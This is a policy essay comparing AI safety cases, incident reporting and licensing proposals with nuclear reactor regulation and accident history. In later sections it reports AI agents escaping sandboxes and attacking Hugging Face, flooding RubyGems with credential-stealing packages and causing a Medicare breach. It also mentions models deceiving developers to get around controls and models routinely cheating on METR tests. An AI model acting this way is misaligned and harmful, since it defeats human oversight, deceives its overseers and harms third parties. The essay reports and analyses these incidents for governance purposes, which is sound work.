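Researchers began proposing safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. That year the UK's AI Security Institute made them part of its research programme, and Anthropic published sketches of what they might contain for more dangerous models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their policies, and Anthropic has since moved further from fixed lists of safeguards towards such arguments.

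Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four types of argument that a developer could make that an AI system is safe. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. If it can, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop it, that it would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The first type is becoming harder to use, because Anthropic's models now pass most of the company's quick tests of biological knowledge. The other three depend on how a model behaves and how well its safeguards work, which are harder to establish than whether it fails a test.

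A safety case can fail because the people preparing it already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. A government-commissioned review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the task as paperwork. Engineers call this "paper safety." An AI company that wants to release a finished model has a similar reason to look for evidence that the model is safe.

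Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases are especially prone to this because developers mostly write them at the end of development. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, with test flights as a final check. Many proposed AI cases rest instead on the developer's failure to find a problem in the finished model. One template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with test results but no argument for why those results are enough. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the case before training, when they can still change the data or the design. This would help, but unexpected abilities may still become visible only after training.

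The arithmetic of long arguments is also discouraging. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. If a case depends on ten independent claims and its authors are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Being 99% sure of the conclusion would require being about 99.9% sure of each claim, and few claims about the inside of an AI model are nearly that certain.

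Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence rather than writing safety cases, because writing one is bad for their thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start. Both could be right, since developers can use a safety case to organise an honest investigation or to disguise a dishonest one. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators also review a "risk case," which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so their rejection is weak evidence against using the two together. A separate team with a reason to find flaws in the argument seems like good protection against paper safety.

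### What AI risk reports contain

Anthropic's Risk Reports are among the closest things to a published safety case for frontier AI. They describe what the company's models can do, how those abilities could lead to a catastrophe, and which safeguards are in place. They usually express the overall risk in words such as "low", whereas a reactor PRA estimates frequencies.

METR's doubts about the August 2026 report concerned a single threshold, but Murray and colleagues criticize the whole industry. They point out that companies mostly measure models' abilities and add safeguards when those abilities reach a set level. Because companies do not measure the risk itself, they cannot show how much the safeguards reduce it or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

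*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies rather than their risk reports. It gave one company 4% for risk modelling. The company had promised to consider whether its systems could cause harm in "special use cases" and to calculate the probability of risks, but had not committed to tracing the steps from a model's abilities to actual harm. To get full marks, a company must model every danger it identifies and publish the results, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

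Rough numbers would make these reports easier to challenge. Two experts can both call a risk "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in a million. If each estimates the separate steps, they can find the step they disagree on and look for evidence about it. In the dispute over automated research, for example, both sides could see from METR's figure of 1.97 how close the models were to Anthropic's threshold.

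## What did reactor accidents change in how the industry is governed?

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up their own inspection body, because a meltdown at one plant could ruin them all. Chernobyl led to a treaty on reporting accidents across borders, and Fukushima led Japan to replace its regulator. Before each accident, someone knew about the danger but failed to fix it or pass on the warning. Since May 2025, the US government has been rewriting its nuclear rules to get reactors built faster.

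### Three Mile Island and the warning from Ohio

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water poured out. A control room light showed that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve, which made the valve seem closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling, so heat from radioactive decay melted about half the core.

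The containment building held most of the radioactive material. *The Need For Change* (1979), by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, gives one estimate of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles. With an average of 0.7, the chance of no extra deaths at all is

e^−0.7 ≈ 0.50

or about half. The financial damage was much clearer, at $1 billion to $2 billion.

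Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also turned off the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident under other conditions. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it still hadn't done so when the accident happened 13 months later.

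Babcock & Wilcox missed other chances to pass the lesson on. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors, and the company had not told its customers. When an engineer at another utility raised a similar concern in 1978, the company took nine months to reply. Even a good warning might not have reached the operators at Three Mile Island, whose training department held one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants.

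The commission found that people in the industry often raised and studied safety problems without resolving them. It also criticised the NRC for concentrating on equipment and large pipe breaks. The rules had become so complicated that companies equated following them with being safe.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need about a minute to take over. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could power the cooling pumps in the meantime as it slowed.

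On April 25, 1986, the regional grid controller asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, which delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to the night shift. The reactor's power then fell almost to zero. Neutron-absorbing fission products built up in the core, and the operators withdrew most of the control rods to compensate. They could raise the power to only 200 megawatts, although the plan called for at least 700. The reactor was now extremely unstable, and during the emergency shutdown the graphite tips on the control rods caused a surge of power. The reactor had no full containment building to hold the radioactive material that escaped.

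The designers had learned about the problem with the rods in 1983, during tests at a plant in Lithuania, but had not fixed it. Soviet officials had also kept quiet about a 1975 accident near Leningrad that showed that this type of reactor was unstable. The operators at Chernobyl broke some rules, but they did not know how dangerous their reactor was.

The secrecy continued after the explosion. Officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat, and the government announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months. In 2005, a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated that radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people, though other estimates are much higher.

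Later in 1986, governments agreed on a treaty that requires countries to report accidents that could spread radioactive material across borders. In 1989, nuclear operators founded an international association to share experience and inspect one another's plants.

### Fukushima

The earthquake of March 11, 2011, cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the backup generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high hit the plant, which had protection against waves of about six metres.

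The water flooded generators in basements, the pumps that carried heat to the sea, and many of the batteries that powered the instruments. Two generators stayed dry but were unusable because their electrical panels had flooded. The fuel in three reactors melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. The only generator that still worked was air-cooled and stood above the flood. It helped save two of the plant's six reactors, so putting more backups in different places could have prevented much of the damage.

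TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Its managers asked for further study instead of building better defences, and told the regulator about the figure four days before the 2011 accident.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The regulator had learned of American measures for coping with a total loss of power, introduced after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but had not passed them on to Japanese operators. Japan abolished the regulator and created a more independent one in September 2012. The United States had separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1975.

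### Licences, inspectors and reports

An American company needs the NRC's permission to build a reactor and to run it, though it can apply for both at once. To get permission, it has to make the case that the reactor will be safe. NRC staff check the design, the site and the emergency plans, and an independent group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews the application. People who live nearby can challenge it at a hearing.

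Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has also kept resident inspectors at every operating plant. There are usually at least two per site. They work there full time and can watch repairs or walk into the control room unannounced. The agency moves them after at most seven years so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect.

Operators must phone the NRC within one to eight hours of many kinds of events, depending on severity, and usually send a written report within 60 days. These reports let the NRC study precursor events, which are minor failures or near misses that show how a serious accident could happen. In 1978, someone at the Rancho Seco plant in California dropped a light bulb into an instrument panel. The short circuit cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor and gave the operators false readings. The water came back before the fuel overheated, so a record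 of meltdowns alone would have missed the event, but NRC analysts later ranked it among the most dangerous in American nuclear history.

### Why companies listened to INPO

In 1979, the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its directors told the NRC that the industry had confused safety with following regulations. INPO was supposed to look for excellence rather than compliance.

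As of 2010, INPO's teams visited each plant every two years and stayed for five or six weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal. The teams included staff from other utilities, who knew from experience what a well-run plant looked like. INPO also writes up accidents and near misses, with recommendations, for the whole industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). The operators at Three Mile Island had needed such a report on the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

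The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine a company or revoke its licence. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its influence partly to its grades, which chief executives discuss with one another and which affect insurance prices. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," one executive told Claims Journal (2010). An executive with a poor grade has to explain it to other executives whose businesses are at risk.

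Some utilities resisted INPO during its first five years, according to Michael Wallace, a former nuclear executive. INPO showed how much pressure it could apply in the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then strongly criticised the owner's management in a letter that other utilities' leaders saw, and the company's two top executives soon left.

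Meltdowns are too rare to show whether INPO works, but plants' ordinary performance improved a lot. Emergency shutdowns fell by about three quarters, and the average plant's output rose from 55% of its maximum in the early 1980s to about 90%. The NRC's rules and better risk calculations probably helped too. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, describes the industry's self-regulation as surprisingly successful.

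The peer pressure worked under unusual conditions. When people proposed a body like INPO for oil drilling, World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* pointed out that only 26 utilities owned all the American reactors, and that they needed the government's permission to operate. Utilities also had less reason than oil companies to hide their methods from competitors. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encourages managers to be honest but prevents people who live near a plant from learning its grade. INPO also did not stop the hole at Davis-Besse from growing for years.

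### Who pays for an accident?

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much nuclear companies must pay after an accident and makes them share the cost. Each plant buys $500 million of insurance. If the damage is greater, every company in the country pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total available is roughly

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion ≈ $15.5 billion

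A company can owe hundreds of millions of dollars for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it another reason to care about INPO's grades. After a serious accident, victims do not have to prove negligence.

But the Japanese government's estimate of the cost of Fukushima is around ten times this total. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if an accident exceeds the limit, so taxpayers might have to cover most of the cost. Critics call the limit a hidden subsidy that weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Supporters reply that no private insurer would cover the full risk and that nobody would build reactors without a limit. In 2024, Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

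### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however well they are managed. Complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly causes the next, leaving little time to recover. A nuclear reactor has both features, whereas a university is complex but usually leaves people time to correct a mistake.

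Perrow added that extra safeguards can make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail. Operators also face contradictory demands, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan immediately. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They found that these organisations trained constantly and rewarded people for reporting mistakes. On one carrier, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, and all landings stopped while the crew searched for it. His superiors praised him at a ceremony the next day. The carriers followed a strict hierarchy in normal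 conditions, but in an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. This directly answers Perrow's claim that no organisation can combine central control with local discretion.

Three Mile Island is also weaker evidence for Perrow's theory than it seems. An unexpected combination of small failures confused the operators, as his theory predicts, but an engineer had described the mistake they made in writing 13 months earlier. The President's commission called such an accident "eventually inevitable" because of poor training, procedures and communication, all of which the industry could improve.

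Still, every large organisation receives many warnings and learns only later which one mattered. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations with good records. A carrier crew practises landings every day, but a reactor crew can practise responding to a meltdown only in a simulator. Neither theory predicts how often accidents should happen, so decades without one would not show which is right.

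### Did regulation make reactors too expensive?

Some supporters of nuclear power think that strict regulation has cost lives. By one widely used estimate, coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03, including deaths from accidents. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year. If a coal plant produces that electricity instead, the expected toll is about

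8 × 25 = 200

deaths a year. The number would be much lower if the alternative were a gas plant or a modern coal plant with good filters, and close to zero if it were wind power.

These supporters can point to the 1970s, when American regulators kept changing the rules for plants already under construction. By 1976, they had required 64 changes to a single reactor. Builders had to tear out finished work while paying interest on their loans. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, makes a similar complaint about INPO, which he thinks pursues safety without considering the cost or the harm from other sources of electricity. INPO's Jeff Place replies that safer plants are cheaper to run, since even a simple scram costs about $10 million.

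Others blame construction and economics. Manufacturers sold some early reactors at a loss to attract customers, so the low prices of the 1960s were misleading. Utilities then ordered larger plants before anyone had finished the smaller ones, and customised nearly every design. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than they expected, and interest rates rose. Utilities cancelled more than 100 orders, about 40% of them before Three Mile Island. In a government survey, executives named regulation as a factor in 38 of 100 cancellations.

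Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2020 that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision exists to satisfy regulators, so the effects of regulation and indirect expenses overlap. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Changing rules probably added a lot to costs in the 1970s. They explain less of the trouble with the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which were finished about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget. The builders started before they had finished the detailed design, and they had little recent experience.

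### The American rewrite since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise all its regulations. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and 18 months, or November 23, 2026, for final rules. The order also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear power by 2050. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners.

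The first major change to the reactor rules became final only on October 22, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The table lists the changes that most affect the safeguards described above.

| Change | Stage |
|---|---|
| More flexible versions of the hearings that the law requires even if nobody objects | Final in April 2026 |
| Applicants can use test results from reactors built for the Energy or War Department | Final in October, in force 30 days after publication |
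| Most contested hearings should end in about a year, and the simplest in six months | Final in October, due to take effect in early December |
| The independent safety committee concentrates on new designs and important safety issues | Issued in November, open to comments until December 17 |
| Fewer reports of non-emergency events, more flexible control-room staffing, different earthquake rules | Proposed, as of late September |
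| A 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing | Proposed in July |
| New radiation protection rules | Proposed in the summer |

The hearing rule does not lower the standards that a reactor must meet, according to *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026). Hearings used to start after the NRC's technical review and often took years, so holding them during the review could save time without reducing safety. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change to its role. However, the committee would no longer have to review applications to extend old reactors' licences, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). An old plant can have problems that nobody has seen before, as Davis-Besse did.

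The proposal to reduce event reports is more worrying. It covers only non-emergency events (Martucci 2026, *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*), and some of those reports are surely a waste of time. But many precursor events are not emergencies, and the reason to collect reports of them is that nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

The NRC also plans fewer inspections. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Before 1979, a long period without public harm had also convinced the industry and its regulator that plants were safe enough.

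Membership in INPO is also voluntary, and many of the new reactor companies have not joined. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Small reactors contain less radioactive material, so the newcomers may not need everything that INPO asks of a large plant. But INPO's success is a poor reason to cut government inspections of companies that don't belong to it.

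Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the NRC is returning to the lax security of the years before September 11, 2001. In *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*, his organisation also objects to the NRC's permit for four small reactors beside a chemical plant in Texas. The developer plans to rely on tough coatings on tiny fuel particles instead of a conventional containment building. The coatings may work very well, but a containment building also protects against mistakes in the analysis of the fuel.

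Other critics blame AI companies' demand for electricity. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that the government was weakening nuclear safety rules to power data centres. The executive order mentions AI among the industries that nuclear energy could supply. Microsoft has agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed Oklo.

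The changes have causes besides AI. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which both parties supported, Congress had already told the NRC to work faster, partly to cut carbon emissions and compete with Russia and China. But data centres have made the demand more urgent, and their owners want power within a few years. If construction problems are the main reason reactors are late and expensive, looser rules will help those owners less than they hope.

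## Should frontier AI be licensed and inspected like reactors and pathogen laboratories?

Nobody needs a licence to develop or release frontier AI in the United States or the European Union. The rules there mainly require the largest developers to write a safety plan, follow it and report certain incidents. California defines those incidents so narrowly that, according to a state official, OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

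People who want stricter AI rules have borrowed five ideas from nuclear power and biosafety: licences, a specialist regulator, an industry inspection body, shared liability and an international agency. Each relied on conditions that AI companies only partly meet.

### A licence before the model runs

A company cannot start a reactor until it has convinced the NRC that the plant will be safe. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, call this principle "affirmative safety" and want to apply it to AI. Developers would have to show that certain risks stay below agreed limits. An unconvinced regulator could refuse permission without proving that the model was dangerous.

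The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. For example, Anthropic's quick biology tests no longer show whether its models are safe or dangerous. Anthropic currently decides what to do about that, but under a licensing system it would have to wait or find better evidence.

OpenAI supported licences in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington research organisation CSIS. The Trump administration briefly considered something similar in spring 2026, after Anthropic reported that its Mythos model could find thousands of software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which companies would release such models "after they've been proven safe." The June order only invites companies to give the government early access.

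The NRC can judge a reactor from a detailed design before it contains any fuel, and the design changes little afterwards. Nobody can fully judge an AI model before training it. Licensing models just before release instead would be too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

A licence for training and internal use would work more like the review of a gain-of-function experiment. The regulator could not know exactly what the developer would create, but it could check the sandboxes, monitoring and security beforehand. It could also require another review if the model proved more capable than expected. Such a licence seems more useful than one for release alone, although it would give the government a say over research that might never lead to a product.

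### A regulator with its own experts

Several writers in Hatz's review want a single outside body to oversee AI developers, as the NRC oversees reactors. Stein and colleagues would divide the work between private auditors, who would check a company's management and security, and government staff, who would do the most safety-critical tests.

Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have the legal right to enter a plant and the expertise to understand what they see there, and their agency does not promote nuclear power. Japan's regulator lacked that independence before Fukushima. An inspector with similar powers at OpenAI in June 2026 could have asked why a hacking test was continuing after a security alert.

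The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed making CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models, according to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. A stronger CAISI would need more independence, or it could have the same conflict of interest that the United States removed from nuclear regulation in 1975.

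### An industry inspection body

Bhardwaj thinks AI companies could act before governments do, and recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model. That would mean a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects American nuclear plants and grades them confidentially.

INPO worked partly because a meltdown at one plant could close all the others, so each company had a reason to restrain the rest. Bhardwaj also calls AI companies "hostages of one another," but the problem Bhardwaj describes is that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow. This gives them a reason to copy the worst behaviour instead of stopping it.

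AI developers may be coming under more of the kind of pressure that nuclear utilities faced. After the 2026 break-ins, California's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI, and politicians called for laws that would affect every developer. But INPO also had the NRC's backing and could borrow inspectors from other utilities. Anthropic would be much less willing than a utility to let a competitor's engineers inspect its work, such as letting OpenAI's engineers study how it trains its models.

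Independent inspectors could solve that problem. METR's staff have already examined private records at both companies, but only on terms the companies accepted. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, whereas an INPO team spent five or six weeks at a plant.

### Shared liability

The Price-Anderson Act makes every reactor owner help pay for a large accident at any plant. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose rules for AI based partly on nuclear law. They think AI companies should be responsible when people misuse their models, just as a nuclear plant's operator remains liable if poor security lets someone else cause harm. They also suggest that a federal body certify companies' safety practices, and point to limits on liability as a way to encourage companies to take part.

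The nuclear fund is large because there are about 95 reactors to pay into it. If five AI developers had the same arrangement, with $500 million of insurance and $158 million from each company, the total would be

$0.5 billion + 5 × $0.158 billion ≈ $1.3 billion

which is barely more than the $1 billion in damage at which California considers an AI accident catastrophic. To match the nuclear total of $15.5 billion, each developer would have to promise about $3 billion.

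Deciding who should pay for damage would also be harder with AI than with reactors. Investigators can trace a radiation leak to a plant, but a criminal might plan a cyberattack with one company's model and write the code with another model whose weights are public. No fund could compensate anyone for human extinction, so the threat of paying damages does little to prevent the worst outcome.

Ordinary courts may already offer part of what Kierans and colleagues want. In a 1932 case, an American court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio, even though few tugboats had one. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be negligent for skipping a cheap, sensible precaution even if its competitors skip it too.

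### An international agency

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually call for an organisation to set standards and check whether countries follow them. The IAEA's inspectors have strong legal powers only when they check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. On reactor safety, the agency publishes standards and sends experts when a government invites them, but it cannot license or close a plant. An AI agency modelled exactly on the IAEA's safety work would therefore have little power over AI companies.

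The weapons inspections depend on a political bargain. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They see no similar shared interest yet in restraining AI. Ding studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, and found that sharing complicated technology required a lot of trust because each side risked revealing secrets.

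A common scale for incidents would be easier to agree on. The IAEA rates nuclear events from 1 to 7, so officials in different countries can quickly tell how serious an event is. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends similar shared procedures for AI but warns that AI incidents often do not fit one category. The nuclear scale partly deals with this by also rating how badly the safeguards failed. On that basis, the Medicare breach could get a high rating even though the agent apparently saw no patients' records.

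### What the law requires in 2026

The main laws resemble one another on safety plans but differ on deadlines and outside checks.

| | Safety plan | Incident reports | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks; companies that sign the code also adopt a safety framework | "Without undue delay," with deadlines in the code that depend on severity | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models |
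| California, SB 53 | Publish a plan and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional, but companies must disclose whether they use them |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a plan and follow it | 72 hours | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a plan and follow it | Same definition of an incident as California | Companies must use an outside evaluator |
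| US government | No binding requirement | No binding requirement | Voluntary tests before release |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. Both once required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement. The Illinois requirement is the state rule closest to an inspection, although the developer hires the evaluator, whereas the NRC sends its own staff.

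California sets no standard that a safety plan must meet. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February, told Fortune (2026) that companies must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it.

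Still, breaking a promise can now lead to a fine, which was not true under Anthropic's 2023 policy. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost at least four times that amount.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends laws like California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. Governments that act too early may get stuck with bad policies, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. Gathering evidence first is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on whether officials can check what companies tell them. At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether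 anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

OpenAI's federal plan would turn the state laws into a national one and stop states from passing their own. A single law would be simpler for companies, but if Congress copied the states' definition of an incident, it would also copy the definition's gaps and prevent California from closing them.

### Incident reports in three industries

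AI developers have to report much less than reactor operators or laboratories that handle select agents, and they have more time to do it.

| | Reactor operator | Select agent laboratory | AI developer in California | AI developer in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | One to eight hours for many events | Immediately after a theft, loss or release | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the code |
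| Details | Usually a written report within 60 days, with causes and repairs | A form within seven days | The date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | Further reports until the company has dealt with the incident |
| Does it count if nobody is hurt? | Yes | Yes | Only for some kinds of deception by a model | Probably, for serious cybersecurity breaches |

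A laboratory must report a missing vial of anthrax even if nobody falls ill, but in California an AI developer must report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Three of the four kinds of incident in the California law require physical harm, according to proposals for changing it that were published alongside the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. One of the three is an accident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, which people would learn about without a report.

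The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this definition to the Hugging Face attack. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to make them do so. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk," which a company can easily dispute. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold."

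A reporting rule that leaves out failures that did little damage is poorly suited to preventing rare, severe accidents, because reports of those failures are the most useful. A similar rule for reactors would have left out the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977.

European law has a different gap. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack that causes no physical damage may not qualify. The European Commission's guidance also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

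OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been publicly released by the time the agents broke in, which probably brought the whole incident under the AI Act. But OpenAI did not report an incident from May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of free software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. It is unclear whether a company has to report an incident that involves only an unreleased model.

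The Medicare breach shows how much reporting deadlines matter. If the clock had started on August 12, 29 days before OpenAI told the Australian government, the deadline would have been August 15 in New York, August 17 under the European code and August 27 in California. A reactor operator would have had to report an urgent event by phone within hours.

California's law probably did not cover the breach, though, and New York's was not yet in force. Under these laws, the report would also have gone to a regulator in the United States or Brussels, which would not necessarily have told Australia. AI has no equivalent of the treaty on cross-border nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl.

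### Better rules for reporting

The Institute for Law & AI wants California to list events that a company can recognise at once, such as stolen weights, a model getting around its controls, or a cyberattack by a model. Developers would report these events even if they caused no harm, along with near misses. The state could demand records and testimony, and companies would have to keep the evidence for five years. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered agencies to recommend changes to the law, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

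In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) suggests a more flexible definition of an incident. Before releasing a model, a company would write a safety case, and an incident would be anything that weakened a claim in that case. If the company claimed that a model could not help an amateur break into a power grid, it would have 24 hours to report evidence that the model had done so. A government agency could then make all relevant developers fix the same weakness.

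This definition would adapt to each new model, but a company could avoid reporting by making vague claims. It would work better with a fixed list of events. Ortega's proposal also covers only released models, so it would need to include internal ones to catch another case like Hugging Face.

Regulators could also receive too many reports. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests, and if developers had to report every attempt, the important cases would be hard to find. Arnold and Llerena propose quick notices for the most severe incidents and periodic, sometimes anonymous, summaries for the rest. California already requires large developers to send summaries, usually every three months, of the risks from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the summaries cover only assessments that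 a company has chosen to do, so a company that looks less carefully for risks has less to report.

Lawmakers must also decide how confidential incident reports should be. The public cannot obtain California's reports through records requests, and companies can remove trade secrets before legislators see them, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary. Some secrecy is sensible because criminals could learn from a report how to repeat an attack. But other developers need to know about the weakness that made the attack possible, and California's law does not let the state send them the report.

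Until more companies have to report incidents, outsiders can learn very little from a company's silence. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* made this point in July 2026, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped. Meta later admitted to incidents of its own.

### Is AI too broad and too fast for this kind of regulation?

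A power plant makes electricity, whereas one AI model may write advertisements, check medical scans and run a company's computers. No single agency could understand all these uses, but an AI regulator would not need to. It could concentrate on how developers protect model weights, contain models during testing and respond to alerts, and leave the use of AI in hospitals and banks to the agencies that already supervise those institutions.

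The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating the few large companies that build the most powerful models, much as governments supervise banks and insurers. This also helps with the speed of AI development. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. After two years, a model just as capable as one at today's limit would need only

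10^26 × 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

calculations and would no longer count. A rule that covered all of a large developer's models would still include it. The weakness of this approach is that a small company could eventually build a dangerous model too.

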